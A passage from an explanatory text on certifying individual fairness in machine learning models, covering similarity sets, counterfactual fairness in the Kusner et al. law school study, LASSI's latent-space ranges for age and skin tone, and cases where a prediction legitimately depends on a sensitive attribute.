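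The strict similarity set gives the opposite results. It holds X at 1.5 and changes only A, so the price based on X stays the same and passes, while the price based on X − A moves from 0.5 to 1.5 and fails. A verifier that uses this set would certify the insurer that overcharges the group and reject the one that corrects for the group's taste in cars.

Who counts as similar then depends on the causal model. The least demanding option uses only features that the sensitive attribute does not influence, but often there are none. Kusner and colleagues found none in their data on 21,790 law students, because they believed that race and sex affected both test scores and grades. They instead built one model on the assumption that a hidden variable, "knowledge", influences the scores, and another on the assumption that the part of each score that race and sex do not predict is fair to use. The typical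 error in predicting first-year grades was 0.929 for the first model and 0.918 for the second, compared with 0.894 for a model that only omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that used all the features. They tested whether the last two models were counterfactually fair by assuming that the "knowledge" model was true.

Kusner and colleagues admit that such assumptions are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many causal models fit the same data. They suggest treating a model as provisional and point to a method that enforces approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

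They also address the claim that race and sex can't be causes, which they consider counterproductive. In their view, changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which can be made on their own. Randomising the names on job applications, for example, changes the race that an employer perceives. This doesn't fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who think that the causal diagrams behind counterfactual fairness are mistaken and that most interpretations of such name experiments make the same mistake.

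A verifier could in principle cover a counterfactual similarity set. Suppose that in a causal model, income rises by 500 with each year of age. The set for a 40-year-old who earns 30,000 would include a 50-year-old who earns 35,000, and all its members would lie on one line. Exact tracing, as for a segment of face codes, could prove that a ReLU network gives everyone on the line the same label. But the proof would concern the right people only if the figure of 500 were correct.

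### Setting the range for age and skin tone

In LASSI, the data regulator sets the generator, the attribute vector and the range. Peychev and colleagues checked that the decoded faces look realistic. This guards against a segment that is too long, but not against one so short that skin tone hardly changes. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* also acknowledges that people may see two faces as similar even when one lies outside the other's set.

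Age has a unit, so its limits are easier to defend. A lender could start at the minimum age for a loan and end at the age of its oldest likely customers. Its choice would be harder to justify if it stopped at 50 because the certificate fails at 55. The range also has to fit the features that stay fixed. An applicant with 30 years of work experience cannot be 18, so a strict set from 18 to 90 includes people who could not exist, and a violation among them may harm nobody. A regulator could narrow the range for that applicant or let experience change with age, which again requires an assumption about how the two are related.

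For skin tone, a regulator could measure skin colour in decoded faces and extend each segment until it reaches the lightest and darkest tones among the people who will use the system. A dark-skinned person's segment would then extend further towards light tones than towards dark ones, unlike in LASSI. Human reviewers could check that expression, apparent age and lighting stay the same. For any attribute, the regulator should fix the set before anyone computes a certified share.

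### When the prediction should change

Sometimes a prediction should depend on the sensitive attribute. A system that decides who may apply for a driving licence must change its answer at the minimum age, so a certificate that its answer stays the same from age 10 to 90 would prove the system faulty. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who point out that a rule of treating like cases alike forbids such cut-offs, since people just below and above the limit are nearly the same age. A regulator can avoid the conflict by starting the certified range at the legal minimum and checking separately that the system refuses everyone younger.

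Affirmative action requires a different kind of set. Fleisher notes that a model that adds points to Black applicants' scores cannot count as fair if its predictions must stay the same whenever the sensitive attribute changes. In his example, a suitable distance would treat a white applicant with a test score of 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 as similar. A certificate can use such a rule, as LCIFR's law school formula shows.

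In other cases only part of the attribute's influence is legitimate, as in Edström and colleagues' reoffending example. For a medical risk that rises steadily with age, a certificate could limit the change per year instead of requiring a constant prediction. With a limit of 2 percentage points a year, the predicted risk could still rise by up to 40 points between the ages of 50 and 70, but it could not jump by 10 points on a single birthday.
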